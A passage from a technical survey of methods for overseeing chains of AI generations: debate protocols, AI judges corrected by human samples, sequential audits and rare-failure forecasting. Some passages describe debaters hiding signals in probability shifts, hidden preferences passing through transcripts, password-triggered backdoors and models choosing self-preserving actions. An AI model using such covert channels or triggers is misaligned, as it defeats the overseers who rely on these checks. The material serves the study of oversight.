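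Suppose Alice presents a 200-step argument with one false step that nobody can locate. Bob can give each step a 99.5% probability of being true, which is reasonable if he knows only that one step is false. Alice can't point to a step where he is clearly wrong, so she loses, as she should. But if all 200 steps were true and Bob gave the same probabilities, each would be off by only half a percentage point. Alice could hardly win on such a small difference, so she would lose even though her argument was correct.

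The protocol therefore requires Alice to find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. If she can't find one, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. The protocol is still safe, because an honest Bob can defeat a false claim whether or not the argument is stable, using not much more computation than Alice.

That guarantee is average-case, meaning that Bob wins on average over a range of questions, and his winning strategy may depend on how Alice plays. The main theorem in an early version of the paper contained an error that came from the definition of stability. Three researchers, now co-authors of the paper, found and corrected it.

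### Sampling an argument by its sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and one of the original authors, replaces the probabilities with a random draw. It starts from a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of catching a lie is at least 17/66, or about one in four.

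If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, one lie is enough to make the claim false, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be safe. The protocol lets him avoid this work by objecting that the argument is too sensitive. If he is right, Alice loses.

The measure behind this is called fractional block sensitivity, or ρ. Each sub-claim gets a weight, so that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 3.9. If the conclusion is false, Alice's lies must form one of these sets, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a lie if he picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight.

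Alice then breaks down the sub-claim that Bob picked, and they repeat the procedure until a person judges the last one. A false claim must rest on at least one false sub-claim at the level below, so Bob's chance of picking a false sub-claim at all k levels is at least 1/ρ^k. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that lower bound is one in 1,024.

The cost depends heavily on how comfortable Alice's margin is:

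| What Alice says about the papers | ρ | ρ^k for five levels |
|---|---|---|
| All agree, and a majority is enough | 2 | 32 |
| Three-quarters agree | 3 | 243 |
| Two-thirds agree | 4 | 1,024 |
| 60% agree | 6 | 7,776 |
| 55% agree | 11 | about 161,000 |
| 50 of 99 agree | 50 | about 313 million |
| All 99 agree, and all must | 99 | about 9.5 billion |

The last figure, 99^5, is also the number of small claims at the bottom of a five-level argument with 99 branches at each level. When an argument needs every part to be true, sampling is no better than checking everything.

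One debate has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, so the two sides have to repeat it. By the rule of three, about 3,070 debates (3 × 1,024) give a 95% chance of catching the claim. At ten minutes per judgment, that takes about 510 hours.

No other protocol can do much better without some extra insight into how people judge. Li, Xun and colleagues prove that if Bob and the judge make m checks between them, Alice can choose a set of lies that overturns the conclusion, with at most an m/ρ^k chance that any of them is checked. To be right 95% of the time whether the claim is true or false, Bob and the judge need at least 0.9 × ρ^k checks, which is 922 in the example. The proof assumes that all the small claims at the bottom are different.

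The new protocol gives a worst-case guarantee for each question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob doesn't have to work out which sub-claims are false, so Alice gains nothing by making them obscure.

The 922 checks don't all have to be human, since the bound includes checks Bob makes by predicting what a person would say. Bob could probably play through the 3,070 debates alone and call in a person only when he disagrees with one of Alice's final answers. That would reduce the human work to about one judgment, but people would have to trust Bob's honesty and his predictions. If people judge every final answer themselves, they hardly need to trust Bob, because an ordinary program could calculate the weights and make the random draw.

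### One AI and no opponent

Debate assumes that the two AIs are equally able, that training gives them the right incentives and that one of them is truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that these assumptions are realistic and do without the second AI. Their protocols are interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover has to convince a much weaker verifier.

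They mainly rely on robustness instead of an opponent. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a share ε of the human answers in it are wrong. In their simplest protocol for this case, the AI first lists every question it would ask people and the answers it expects, then sends a cryptographic fingerprint of the list so that it can't change the list later. Next, it gives a short cryptographic proof that these answers lead to the result it claims. Finally, the verifier picks random entries from the list and asks people whether the answers are right.

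By the rule of three, if about 3/ε checks find no errors (300 for ε = 1%), we can be 95% confident that at most a share ε of the answers are wrong. Here that bound on the average error rate is enough to guarantee the result, because a robust computation tolerates the errors that the sample may have missed. The guarantee holds as long as the AI can't break the cryptography.

Reversing very few of the bottom-level answers can overturn an argument with many levels. If reversing a fifth of the answers that directly support a claim is enough to overturn it, reversing 0.2^5, or about 0.03%, of the bottom-level answers can overturn the conclusion of a five-level argument. The number of checks needed then rises from 300 to about 9,400.

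Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that needs only one query and no robustness, but it works only if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a simple kind of algebraic formula. Developers can convert a database into that form, but there is no obvious way to convert human judgment.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that some such restriction is unavoidable, because no protocol with a single prover can verify every computation that consults an oracle while making far fewer queries than the computation does.

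A simplified case shows why. Suppose a claim is true only if people would answer yes to all of 1,000 unrelated questions, and the verifier asks 300 of them. The AI says all the answers are yes. If one answer is actually no, there is a 70% chance that the verifier doesn't ask that question. Everything the verifier sees is then the same as if the claim were true, so it has to accept. Messages from the AI can't help, because a dishonest AI can send the same ones an honest AI would. In a debate, an honest Bob could point to the question with the wrong answer.

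*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes another way round the result, in which whoever gives an answer also signs it digitally. The AI can then prove that it holds a complete set of signed answers that lead to its conclusion, so the verifier doesn't have to ask anyone again. Verifying work that people have already done then takes little effort, but people still have to answer every question once.

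### Certificates that rest on earlier certificates

None of these papers deals with chains of AI generations, but the bound on sensitive arguments matters for them. Suppose the safety assessment of generation N+1 relies on generation N having graded its answers honestly, the case for N's honesty relies on N−1, and so on back to the first generation. A debate about the latest generation may have to go through all the earlier ones, so its depth would grow with the length of the chain, and the work required would grow exponentially.

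Even with one level per generation and ρ = 2, the lowest sensitivity in the table, a chain of 20 generations needs about a million (2^20) checks. With ρ = 4, it needs about a trillion.

The amount of human checking stays manageable if people settle the question for each generation when it arises. With ρ = 4 and five levels per assessment, each generation needs a multiple of 1,024 checks, however many generations came before it. To limit the chance of a false verdict anywhere in 20 generations to 5%, each assessment needs ln 400 × 1,024, or about 6,100, debates. That takes about 1,000 hours of human judgment per generation. The total grows roughly in proportion to the length of the chain.

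Digital signatures would let later assessors treat these verdicts as settled without repeating the work. But a verdict covers only the question debated. If people established that generation N behaved well in tests, they would still have to examine how it graded generation N+1.

### How realistic the assumptions are

A suitable Bob is hard to find in a chain. Generation N is the natural critic of N+1, but it is probably less capable. A second copy of N+1 would be just as capable, but it might have the same blind spots or hidden aims. This matters a lot in doubly-efficient debate, where Bob has to find the false step himself, but much less under the sensitivity protocol, provided people judge all the final answers.

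That protocol relies more heavily on the judges. In its basic form, a single contradiction from a judge defeats Alice. If people wrongly contradict a true answer 1% of the time, an honest Alice would face about 31 false alarms over 3,070 debates, while a dishonest one would face roughly the same number plus about three real detections. Telling the two apart by counting contradictions would then take about 120,000 debates.

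Rechecking the disputed answers takes much less work. If a contradiction counts only when two more reviewers agree with it, and their mistakes are independent, the expected number of false alarms falls from 31 to 0.003, with only a few dozen extra judgments. Rechecking doesn't help if the reviewers tend to make the same mistake, and Alice could base her lies on questions that people usually get wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list wrong human answers as an open problem.

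Someone also has to check that the sub-claims settle the claim above them. Li, Xun and colleagues assume that all sides agree in advance on a simple rule for this, such as a majority vote among papers. But choosing the rule takes judgment, and a poor rule would undermine every debate that uses it.

Safety arguments often need several things to be true at once. An assessment might require sound tests, a model that didn't recognise them and clean training data. ρ is then only 3, which is no obstacle. The 200-step argument has a ρ of 200, so a laboratory would have to rebuild it with fewer necessary steps and several lines of evidence for each. Chen and colleagues suggest adding similar redundancy to human answers by rephrasing a question or asking several people. That seems good practice anyway, since an argument that fails if any one of 200 human judgments is wrong deserves little trust.

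Experiments have not yet tested these protocols closely. Li, Xun and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024, with setups inspired by the theory, as some evidence that debate helps certain limited AI judges check other models' output. They also mention a 2025 system for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. This work is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the arguments a laboratory needs for a safety assessment can have low sensitivity.

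Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can have unwanted effects. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater usually has many ways to win honestly and can choose among them for its own purposes. For example, a debater could prove that a bridge is unsafe with evidence that also suggests the owners neglected it. In the version of doubly-efficient debate for uncertain human answers, a debater can shift its probabilities within the permitted error and so convey extra information over many rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking the average shift over a series of rounds as well as the shift in each round. This leaves less room for such signals but gives the verifier more work.

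In a chain, the risk is probably greatest if a laboratory trains the next generation on the debate transcripts. A transcript has far more room to pass on hidden preferences than the number sequences in the owl experiment. Training only on the verdicts would remove most of that room, but the successor would learn nothing from the arguments.

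## AI judges corrected by a small human sample

In a debate, people settle one disputed step at a time. In a simpler design, an AI judge scores every item and people score a small random sample of them. The laboratory uses the sample to estimate the average difference between the judge's scores and human scores, then adjusts the judge's overall average by that amount.

Developers already rely heavily on AI judges. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges being used to compare models, supply rewards during training and filter synthetic data. Sometimes a model replaces the people who should be checking the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, human experts scored 15 of 54 code directories, and a model calibrated to those experts labelled the other 39. The study describes this as a real weakness because its agreement figures mostly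 compare one model with another.

### Why a judge's raw scores can mislead

Suppose an AI judge marks a test using its own answers as the key, and 84% of those answers are right. A model that gives the same answers as the judge scores 100%, while a model that answers everything correctly scores 84%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this can reverse a whole ranking. If the questions have two possible answers and several models are right wherever the judge is right, the more accurate a model is, the lower it scores. In a chain where generation N marks its successors this way, a more accurate successor could therefore score lower than a less accurate one.

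High agreement with people does not prevent such errors. A judge that agrees with them on 95% of items can still overstate or understate the failure rate by up to five percentage points. A judge can also agree with people on nearly every item without being able to detect flaws. If 1% of items are flawed and a judge flags a random 1%, it agrees with people about 98% of the time and has no bias on average, but its flags give no information about which items are flawed.

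### The judge's average plus a correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For an average, it is an old estimator from survey sampling. If the judge scores a pool of M items and people score n randomly chosen ones, the estimate is

judge's mean over the pool + mean of (human score − judge's score) over the sample.

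The second term estimates the judge's bias and removes it, so the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. Its variance is approximately

Var(judge) / M + Var(human − judge) / n.

With a large pool, the first part is tiny. The second depends on how much the judge's error varies from item to item. A judge that rated every answer one point too high would do no harm, because even a small sample would reveal the exact error.

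A poor judge, however, can add more noise than it removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore introduce a weight, λ:

human mean on the sample + λ × (judge's mean over the pool − judge's mean on the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + n/M) × Var(judge)), which the auditor can estimate from the data. For a large pool, the variance is then

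Var(human) × (1 − c²) / n,

where c is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Each human check is therefore worth 1/(1 − c²) checks without a judge. At c = 0.7 the factor is 1/0.51, or about 2, and at c = 0.9 it is 1/0.19, or about 5. At c = 0.5 it is only 1.3. With a large enough sample, the tuned estimate is never less precise than human scores alone.

### An audit of 1,000 items

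Suppose generation N+1 produces 100,000 answers, and the judge flags 8,000 of them, or 8%, as flawed. People check 1,000 at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Judge: flawed | Judge: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: flawed | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| People: sound | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

In the sample, people find 10% flawed and the judge finds 9%, so the judge is one percentage point too low. The corrected estimate is 8% + 1%, or 9%.

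The difference between the human and the judge's verdict is +1 for 30 items, −1 for 20 and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.0499. The margin for 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.0499/1,000 + 0.0736/100,000) = 1.4 points,

so the interval runs from 7.6% to 10.4%. The human scores alone would give 10% plus or minus 1.9 points. The correlation is 0.71 and the best λ about 0.8, so the tuned estimate is 9.2% plus or minus 1.3 points. Without the judge, people would have to check about 2,000 answers for the same precision.

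As with the rule of three, the size of the pool hardly matters and the guarantee is average-case. If reviewers notice only 80% of flaws, the estimate settles at 80% of the true rate, and the interval doesn't widen to account for the missed flaws.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) adds the judge's running costs to the comparison. By its formula, the untuned correction would save money here if one AI verdict cost less than about 8% of a human check. Most verdicts probably cost far less than that, but those from an agent that runs tests before it answers may not.

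### A weaker judge can at best halve the human work

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt also prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many items the judge scores.

The exact conditions are narrower than that summary suggests. Each verdict has to be a yes or no, people have to check a random sample, and the method has to treat the judge as a black box. The judge's rate of agreement with people must also be at least 50% and no higher than the model's accuracy on the task. This upper limit compares accuracy at judging with accuracy at the task, which makes most sense when the two are about equally hard.

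Counting mistakes shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model produces 100 flawed answers in 10,000, and the judge also makes 100 mistakes. If the judge catches every flaw, all its mistakes are false alarms, so it flags 200 answers and half of them are sound. If the judge misses 40 flaws, it catches 60 and raises 60 false alarms, so half of its flags are still wrong. The first case is the best one, and its c² of 0.495 gives a saving factor of 1.98.

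The same calculation works for other levels of accuracy. If the judge makes r times as many mistakes as the model, and flaws are rare, c² can reach about 1/(1 + r), so the saving factor can reach about 1 + 1/r:

| Judge's mistakes compared with the model's | Largest saving factor | Human checks that replace 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as many | 11 | 91 |
| Half as many | 3 | 333 |
| Equally many | 2 | 500 |
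| Twice as many | 1.5 | 667 |
| Five times as many | 1.2 | 833 |
| Ten times as many | 1.1 | 909 |

When generation N judges a stronger N+1, it is likely to fall in the lower half of the table. As N+1 improves, its flaws become rarer, and N's false alarms and oversights obscure them. Each generation then needs almost as many human checks as it would without a judge. N+1 could judge itself instead, but Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that models rate their own outputs too favourably.

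In the experiments, savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best possible savings factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The factor stayed below two when GPT-4 judged six chatbots on a test of following instructions. Letting the judge give its confidence as a probability helped somewhat, but the factor was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are now old, but the theorem does not depend on which models are involved.

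A laboratory might get around the limit when checking is much easier than doing the work, as when a program passes or fails its tests. It might also do so by training a specialised judge, if it has enough data, or by choosing its human sample more carefully than at random. Dorner and colleagues tried sampling separately within groups of similar items, but at the frontier the judge still rarely reduced the number of human labels needed by more than half.

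### A new correction for every generation

A correction for the judge's bias measured on one generation can be wrong for the next, because the judge may miss more flaws. Suppose generation N has a true failure rate of 10%, and the judge behaves as in the table of 1,000 answers. It catches 70% of flaws and wrongly flags 2.2% of sound answers, so it reports a rate of 9% and the correction adds one percentage point. Generation N+1 also fails 10% of the time, but its flaws are subtler and the judge catches only 30% of them. The judge now reports 5%. With the old correction, the estimated failure rate falls from 10% to 6%, although the true rate has not changed.

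Correcting for the judge's two accuracy rates instead of its average bias doesn't solve the problem. With the old rates, the estimate is (5% − 2.2%) / (70% − 2.2%), or about 4%, which is even further from the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) claims that its corrected estimate stays unbiased when the test data differ from the calibration data, under an assumption about the judge. The natural assumption is that the judge catches the same share of flaws in both. That is doubtful in a chain, especially if training has rewarded N+1 for outputs that the judge approves.

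*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to report whether they share a calibration sample between models and to justify any sharing. It also advises them to compare the judge's quality on each model, because a clear difference is a strong warning against sharing. When two models are nearly tied, even a small leftover bias can make the worse one look better.

Some human labels are still necessary. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies judges that compare pairs of outputs. It finds that the data alone generally can't separate a judge's preference for, say, longer answers from a real difference in quality, so any correction made without trusted labels depends on an assumption. A few trusted labels can test that assumption, separately for each judge, task and suspected bias.

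The human workload therefore grows slightly faster than the number of generations, because the confidence level has to hold for the whole chain. Splitting a 5% chance of error over 20 generations, as before, leaves 0.25% for each interval. This raises the multiplier in the margin from 1.96 to 3.02, so people need to check about 2.4 times as many items per generation to keep the same margin.

### Looking at the results more than once

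Auditors of a live system usually want to check results as they arrive and stop once they have seen enough. Ordinary 95% intervals don't account for this, so an auditor who keeps checking until the result looks good will often be falsely reassured. If an auditor computes a new interval at each of 20 evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one of them misses the true value is about 25%.

One solution is to treat the audit as a series of bets. An auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the hypothesis that at least 1% of items are flawed. Each random check that finds a sound item multiplies the stake by 1.00808, and each flaw multiplies it by 0.2. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the average factor is

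0.99 × 1.00808 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1,

so the auditor has no expected profit, and at higher failure rates the auditor loses on average. In a game like that, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most one in 20. When the stake reaches 20 dollars, the auditor can therefore reject the hypothesis with 95% confidence, no matter how many times they have looked. Statisticians call the stake an e-value.

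If the auditor finds no flaws, the stake reaches 20 dollars after 373 checks, whereas a plan fixed in advance needs 299. The extra 74 checks let the auditor continue after finding a flaw, which takes about 200 more clean checks to offset. For a chain of 20 generations, a separate bet on each one with a target of 400 dollars keeps the chance of any false assurance below 5%, and requires 745 clean checks per generation.

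To build a confidence sequence, the auditor runs such a bet against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates not yet rejected. With 95% probability, this range contains the true rate at every point in the audit.

*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) combines the bets with an AI judge's predictions and lets developers update the judge during the audit. The original method requires a judge independent of the human sample, because a judge trained on those labels would look too accurate on them and the correction would be too small. The paper reports that its method often cut data costs by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in its case studies. A laboratory should expect much smaller savings when its judge is weaker than the model under test.

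These guarantees assume that the failure rate stays constant. If a system works well for six months and then deteriorates, the early results can hide the decline for a long time. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* therefore includes a version for detecting changes in the rate, which is closer to what an auditor of drift needs.

### When people see only the doubtful cases

When people check a random sample, most of their effort goes to easy items. Sending them the cases that are hard for the judge can be more efficient for improving training data. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public datasets, one of 161,000 pairs of chatbot responses and one of 93,000 pairs of summaries. The aim was to label the better text in each pair as people would.

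1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model, which learns to score responses, on these labels.
3. Where the reward model strongly agrees with GPT-4o's label, they keep it. Where it strongly disagrees, they reverse the label without asking anyone.
4. Human labels go to doubtful pairs, starting with those where the reward model leans most against GPT-4o.
5. The researchers retrain the reward model on the human labels, which they repeat to give them more weight, and on the AI labels that look reliable. Then they start again from step 3.

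With human labels for 6% of the chatbot pairs, accuracy on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. For the summaries, human labels for 7% raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. At 6%, each targeted label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a randomly chosen one on the chatbot pairs and 5.3 times as much on the summaries. A version that started from a smaller model's labels and used no human labels was still only about 76% accurate on the chatbot pairs after five rounds, compared with 88% with human labels.

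However, all the "human" labels in this experiment came from existing datasets, and the researchers had reversed 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in the other because they conflicted with a reward model's predictions. They did this to remove human mistakes, and it improved the models they later trained. But it also made the reference labels more like what a reward model can learn, which probably makes a method built around reward models look better than it should. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the final comparison, in which their models beat ones trained entirely on human labels.

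Targeting also biases the simple estimate of the failure rate, which is the share of checked answers that are flawed. Suppose a judge is uncertain about 10,000 of 100,000 answers, and 20% of those are flawed. If 0.5% of the other 90,000 are flawed, the true failure rate is 2.45%. But if people check 800 of the uncertain answers and 200 of the others, they will find about 161 flaws in 1,000, or 16.1%.

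The remedy is to weight each checked answer by one divided by its chance of selection. An uncertain answer had an 8% chance, so it represents 12.5 answers, while a confident one had a 0.22% chance and represents 450. The 160 flaws found among the uncertain answers then count as 2,000 and the single flaw among the confident ones counts as 450, which gives the correct total of 2,450. To correct a judge's average, the auditor applies the same weights to the differences between human and AI scores.

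The weights also show why it is easy to check too many uncertain answers. In this example, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.92 points, barely below the 0.96 points from a purely random sample. Finding one more or one fewer flaw among the confident answers changes the estimate by 0.45 points. The best plan checks each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its scores. Here that means checking only 387 uncertain answers and 613 confident ones, even though the uncertain group contains four-fifths of the flaws. This reduces the margin to 0.64 points. *Metric Match* (2026) describes a wider family of methods that choose items by how much they contribute to the variance.

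In practice, auditors have to learn these quantities as they go, and the savings in recent studies are modest. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, divide a fixed number of human labels among several tasks and shift them towards those where the AI predictions prove least reliable. This took up to 22.7% fewer labels than an equal split in one test and up to 4.5% fewer in another. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines targeting with continuous monitoring. A rule that learned where to audit used 10.4% fewer human labels than uniform sampling. Targeting by the judge's own uncertainty did about as well as uniform sampling, and targeting by disagreement between several judges did markedly worse.

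A laboratory can use targeted checks to repair its training data, but it still needs some random checks of the answers the judge scores with high confidence. If those answers have no chance of being selected, weighting the sample cannot correct for their absence, and the estimate will miss any flaws in the answers the judge confidently approves. Even random checks will usually miss very rare flaws.

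## Rare failures: what failure-free testing of software and language models can show

Aircraft engineers had to deal with very rare failures long before AI laboratories did. The most commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft probably has many critical systems. They argued that no practical amount of testing can show that complex software is this reliable. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

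### What a clean test of aircraft software shows

Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If its failure rate is constant, it runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. By the rule of three, they would need to run those copies for about 340 years without any failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is that low.

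Repairing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the test enough, because frequent bugs appear early and the ones that remain are rare. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If later bugs became rarer at the same pace, engineers would have to remove 23 of them to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

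They also ask what a clean test says about the future. Suppose that every failure rate λ seemed equally plausible before the test. After t₀ hours without a failure, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λt₀), and at that rate the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging over all the rates gives

chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, a system therefore has an even chance of running another thousand without failure, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running another million.

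Someone with good reason to trust the software before testing can be more confident, but almost all of that confidence comes from the earlier belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, engineers want even odds that the software will run for a million hours without failure, but they can test it for only a thousand. To conclude that it has those odds, they essentially have to believe it does before they start testing.

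A good record with earlier products gives only limited support for trusting the next one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and every success rate seemed equally plausible at first, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 sound generations in an AI chain, that chance is 21/22, which leaves about a 4.5% chance that the next generation is unsound. Even this assumes that the generations are comparable and that people know the first 20 were sound.

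Tests of an old version also provide weaker evidence about a new one. Any repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, and Littlewood and Strigini see another long test run as the only way to rule this out with high confidence. Engineers can still rely on some of the old evidence if they change one part at a time and understand how it interacts with the rest. That is difficult with a new AI generation, because training can change all of a model's parameters at once.

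Engineers have responded partly by certifying software on the quality of its development process instead of a measured failure rate. They also try to avoid needing such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant also needs separate safety mechanisms. An AI laboratory could follow the same principle by ensuring that no single output can cause a disaster.

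### One failure in a million answers

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million checks with no failures. At ten minutes each, checking one generation would take one person 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day.

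Running the tests is easier than it was for Butler and Finelli, because a laboratory can run thousands of copies of a model at high speed, but judging the answers is difficult. An AI judge could read all 3 million, but the bound would then depend on the probability that the judge detects this particular failure, which is hard to measure if nobody has seen an example.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula can be applied to numbers of answers as well as hours of operation. If 10,000 checked answers contain no failures, and people have no other reason to trust the model, the chance that the next billion answers will also contain none is about one in 100,000.

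A good sample average can hide most of the expected harm. Suppose that 1% of answers contain an ordinary flaw that costs $100, and one in a million causes a disaster that costs $100 million. On average, the ordinary flaws cost $1 per answer and the disasters cost $100. An auditor who samples 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of seeing no disaster, and would then typically estimate the cost at $1 per answer, with a 95% margin of about 20 cents. The true figure is $101. The margin doesn't account for the disasters because the auditor calculates it from the same sample. Good average performance is not enough here because the stakes are not low in Christiano's sense.

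### Checking the most suspicious items

People can find rare failures with far fewer checks if an AI screener first ranks the items by how suspicious they look. Suppose one item in 100,000 is a failure and the screener puts 90% of the failures in the top 1%. In a pool of 10 million items, 90 failures would then be among the 100,000 most suspicious items and ten among the other 9.9 million.

The failure rate in the top 1% is 0.09%, so about 3,300 random checks there have a 95% chance of finding a failure. That takes 550 hours. Checking the whole pool at random would take 300,000 checks, or 50,000 hours, for the same chance. But the ten failures outside the top 1% are practically invisible, since finding one of them would take about 3 million checks. A weaker screener leaves more failures outside the top 1%:

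| Share of failures in the top 1% | Checks in the top 1% to find one | Checks in the remaining 99% to find one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,300 | 3 million |
| 50% | 6,000 | 590,000 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 330,000 |
| 1% (no better than chance) | 300,000 | 300,000 |

If people check 3,300 of the most suspicious items and find no failures, they have good evidence only about those items. To draw a conclusion about the whole pool, they also need to know what share of all failures the screener ranks in the top 1%, and measuring that share takes known failures. If the screener put 27 out of 30 planted failures (90%) in the top 1%, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from 73% to 98%. That interval applies only to failures that resemble the planted ones. A kind of failure that nobody has imagined could rank anywhere, especially if the screener has the same blind spots as the model.

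People need to measure the screener's success rate again for every generation, as with the correction for an AI judge. If only 10% of N+1's failures reached the top 1%, people would find an average of 0.3 failures in 3,300 checks instead of three, and could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the model.

Importance sampling estimates how common a failure is by testing the model under conditions that make failures more likely. Developers then weight the results to correct for this, as auditors do for targeted human checks. If a certain kind of prompt makes up half of the test but only one in 100,000 real prompts, each failure on it counts as 1/50,000 of a failure.

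*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a recent method by Angell and colleagues, who alter a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe variant. They collect harmful answers from the variant and weight them by how likely the original model is to give them. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for the original to fail. But the estimate leaves out any kind of harmful answer that the variant doesn't produce, and each new generation of models probably needs a new variant.

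### Forecasting failures from near misses

Jones and colleagues use near misses to forecast failures that have not happened yet. A model that refuses a harmful request in a test may still comply once if someone repeats the request 10,000 times. The researchers call the chance that a given query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, written here as q. Some queries have a much higher q than others, and the highest q is likely to be greater in a larger pool of queries.

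Their method has four steps:

1. Take a few hundred queries from the same source as the queries expected after release, and measure q for each.
2. Keep the ten highest values.
3. Convert each value to −ln(−ln q), plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a high value is, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Let Q(n) be the level of q that one query in n exceeds. If the line is straight, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose one query in 100 exceeds 0.01% and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.1%. The values of −ln Q(n) are then 9.2 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. The forecast is that one query in 10,000 exceeds 0.56% and one in 100,000 exceeds 2.1%.

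Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024 by forecasting results for sets of queries up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set. Most tests concerned instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all test sizes the share was 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Together, these figures imply that the remaining forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. These errors are less serious than they sound, because the forecasts concerned the tiny probability that a model would write one exact sentence. When the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a key word, the average error was a factor of about 1.5. In a safety test, overestimating the probability is better than underestimating it,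 and the main method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole distribution of q.

They also forecast how often different system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model, would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful.

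The method assumes that failures nobody has seen lie on the same line as the near misses. This is plausible for a refusal that weakens gradually as requests become more persuasive. The method would not work for a model that behaves well until it sees a secret password, because q could be close to zero for every query without the password. It also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, but attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, far more than they tested.

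Each new generation needs its own fitted line, because the old line describes only the old model. Fitting it takes little human work but a lot of automatic sampling. In the test with whole answers, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and graded them by searching for a keyword. For a chain, the method may be most useful as an early warning, because the highest values of q could start to rise before any failure occurs.

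### Estimating a probability without waiting for the event

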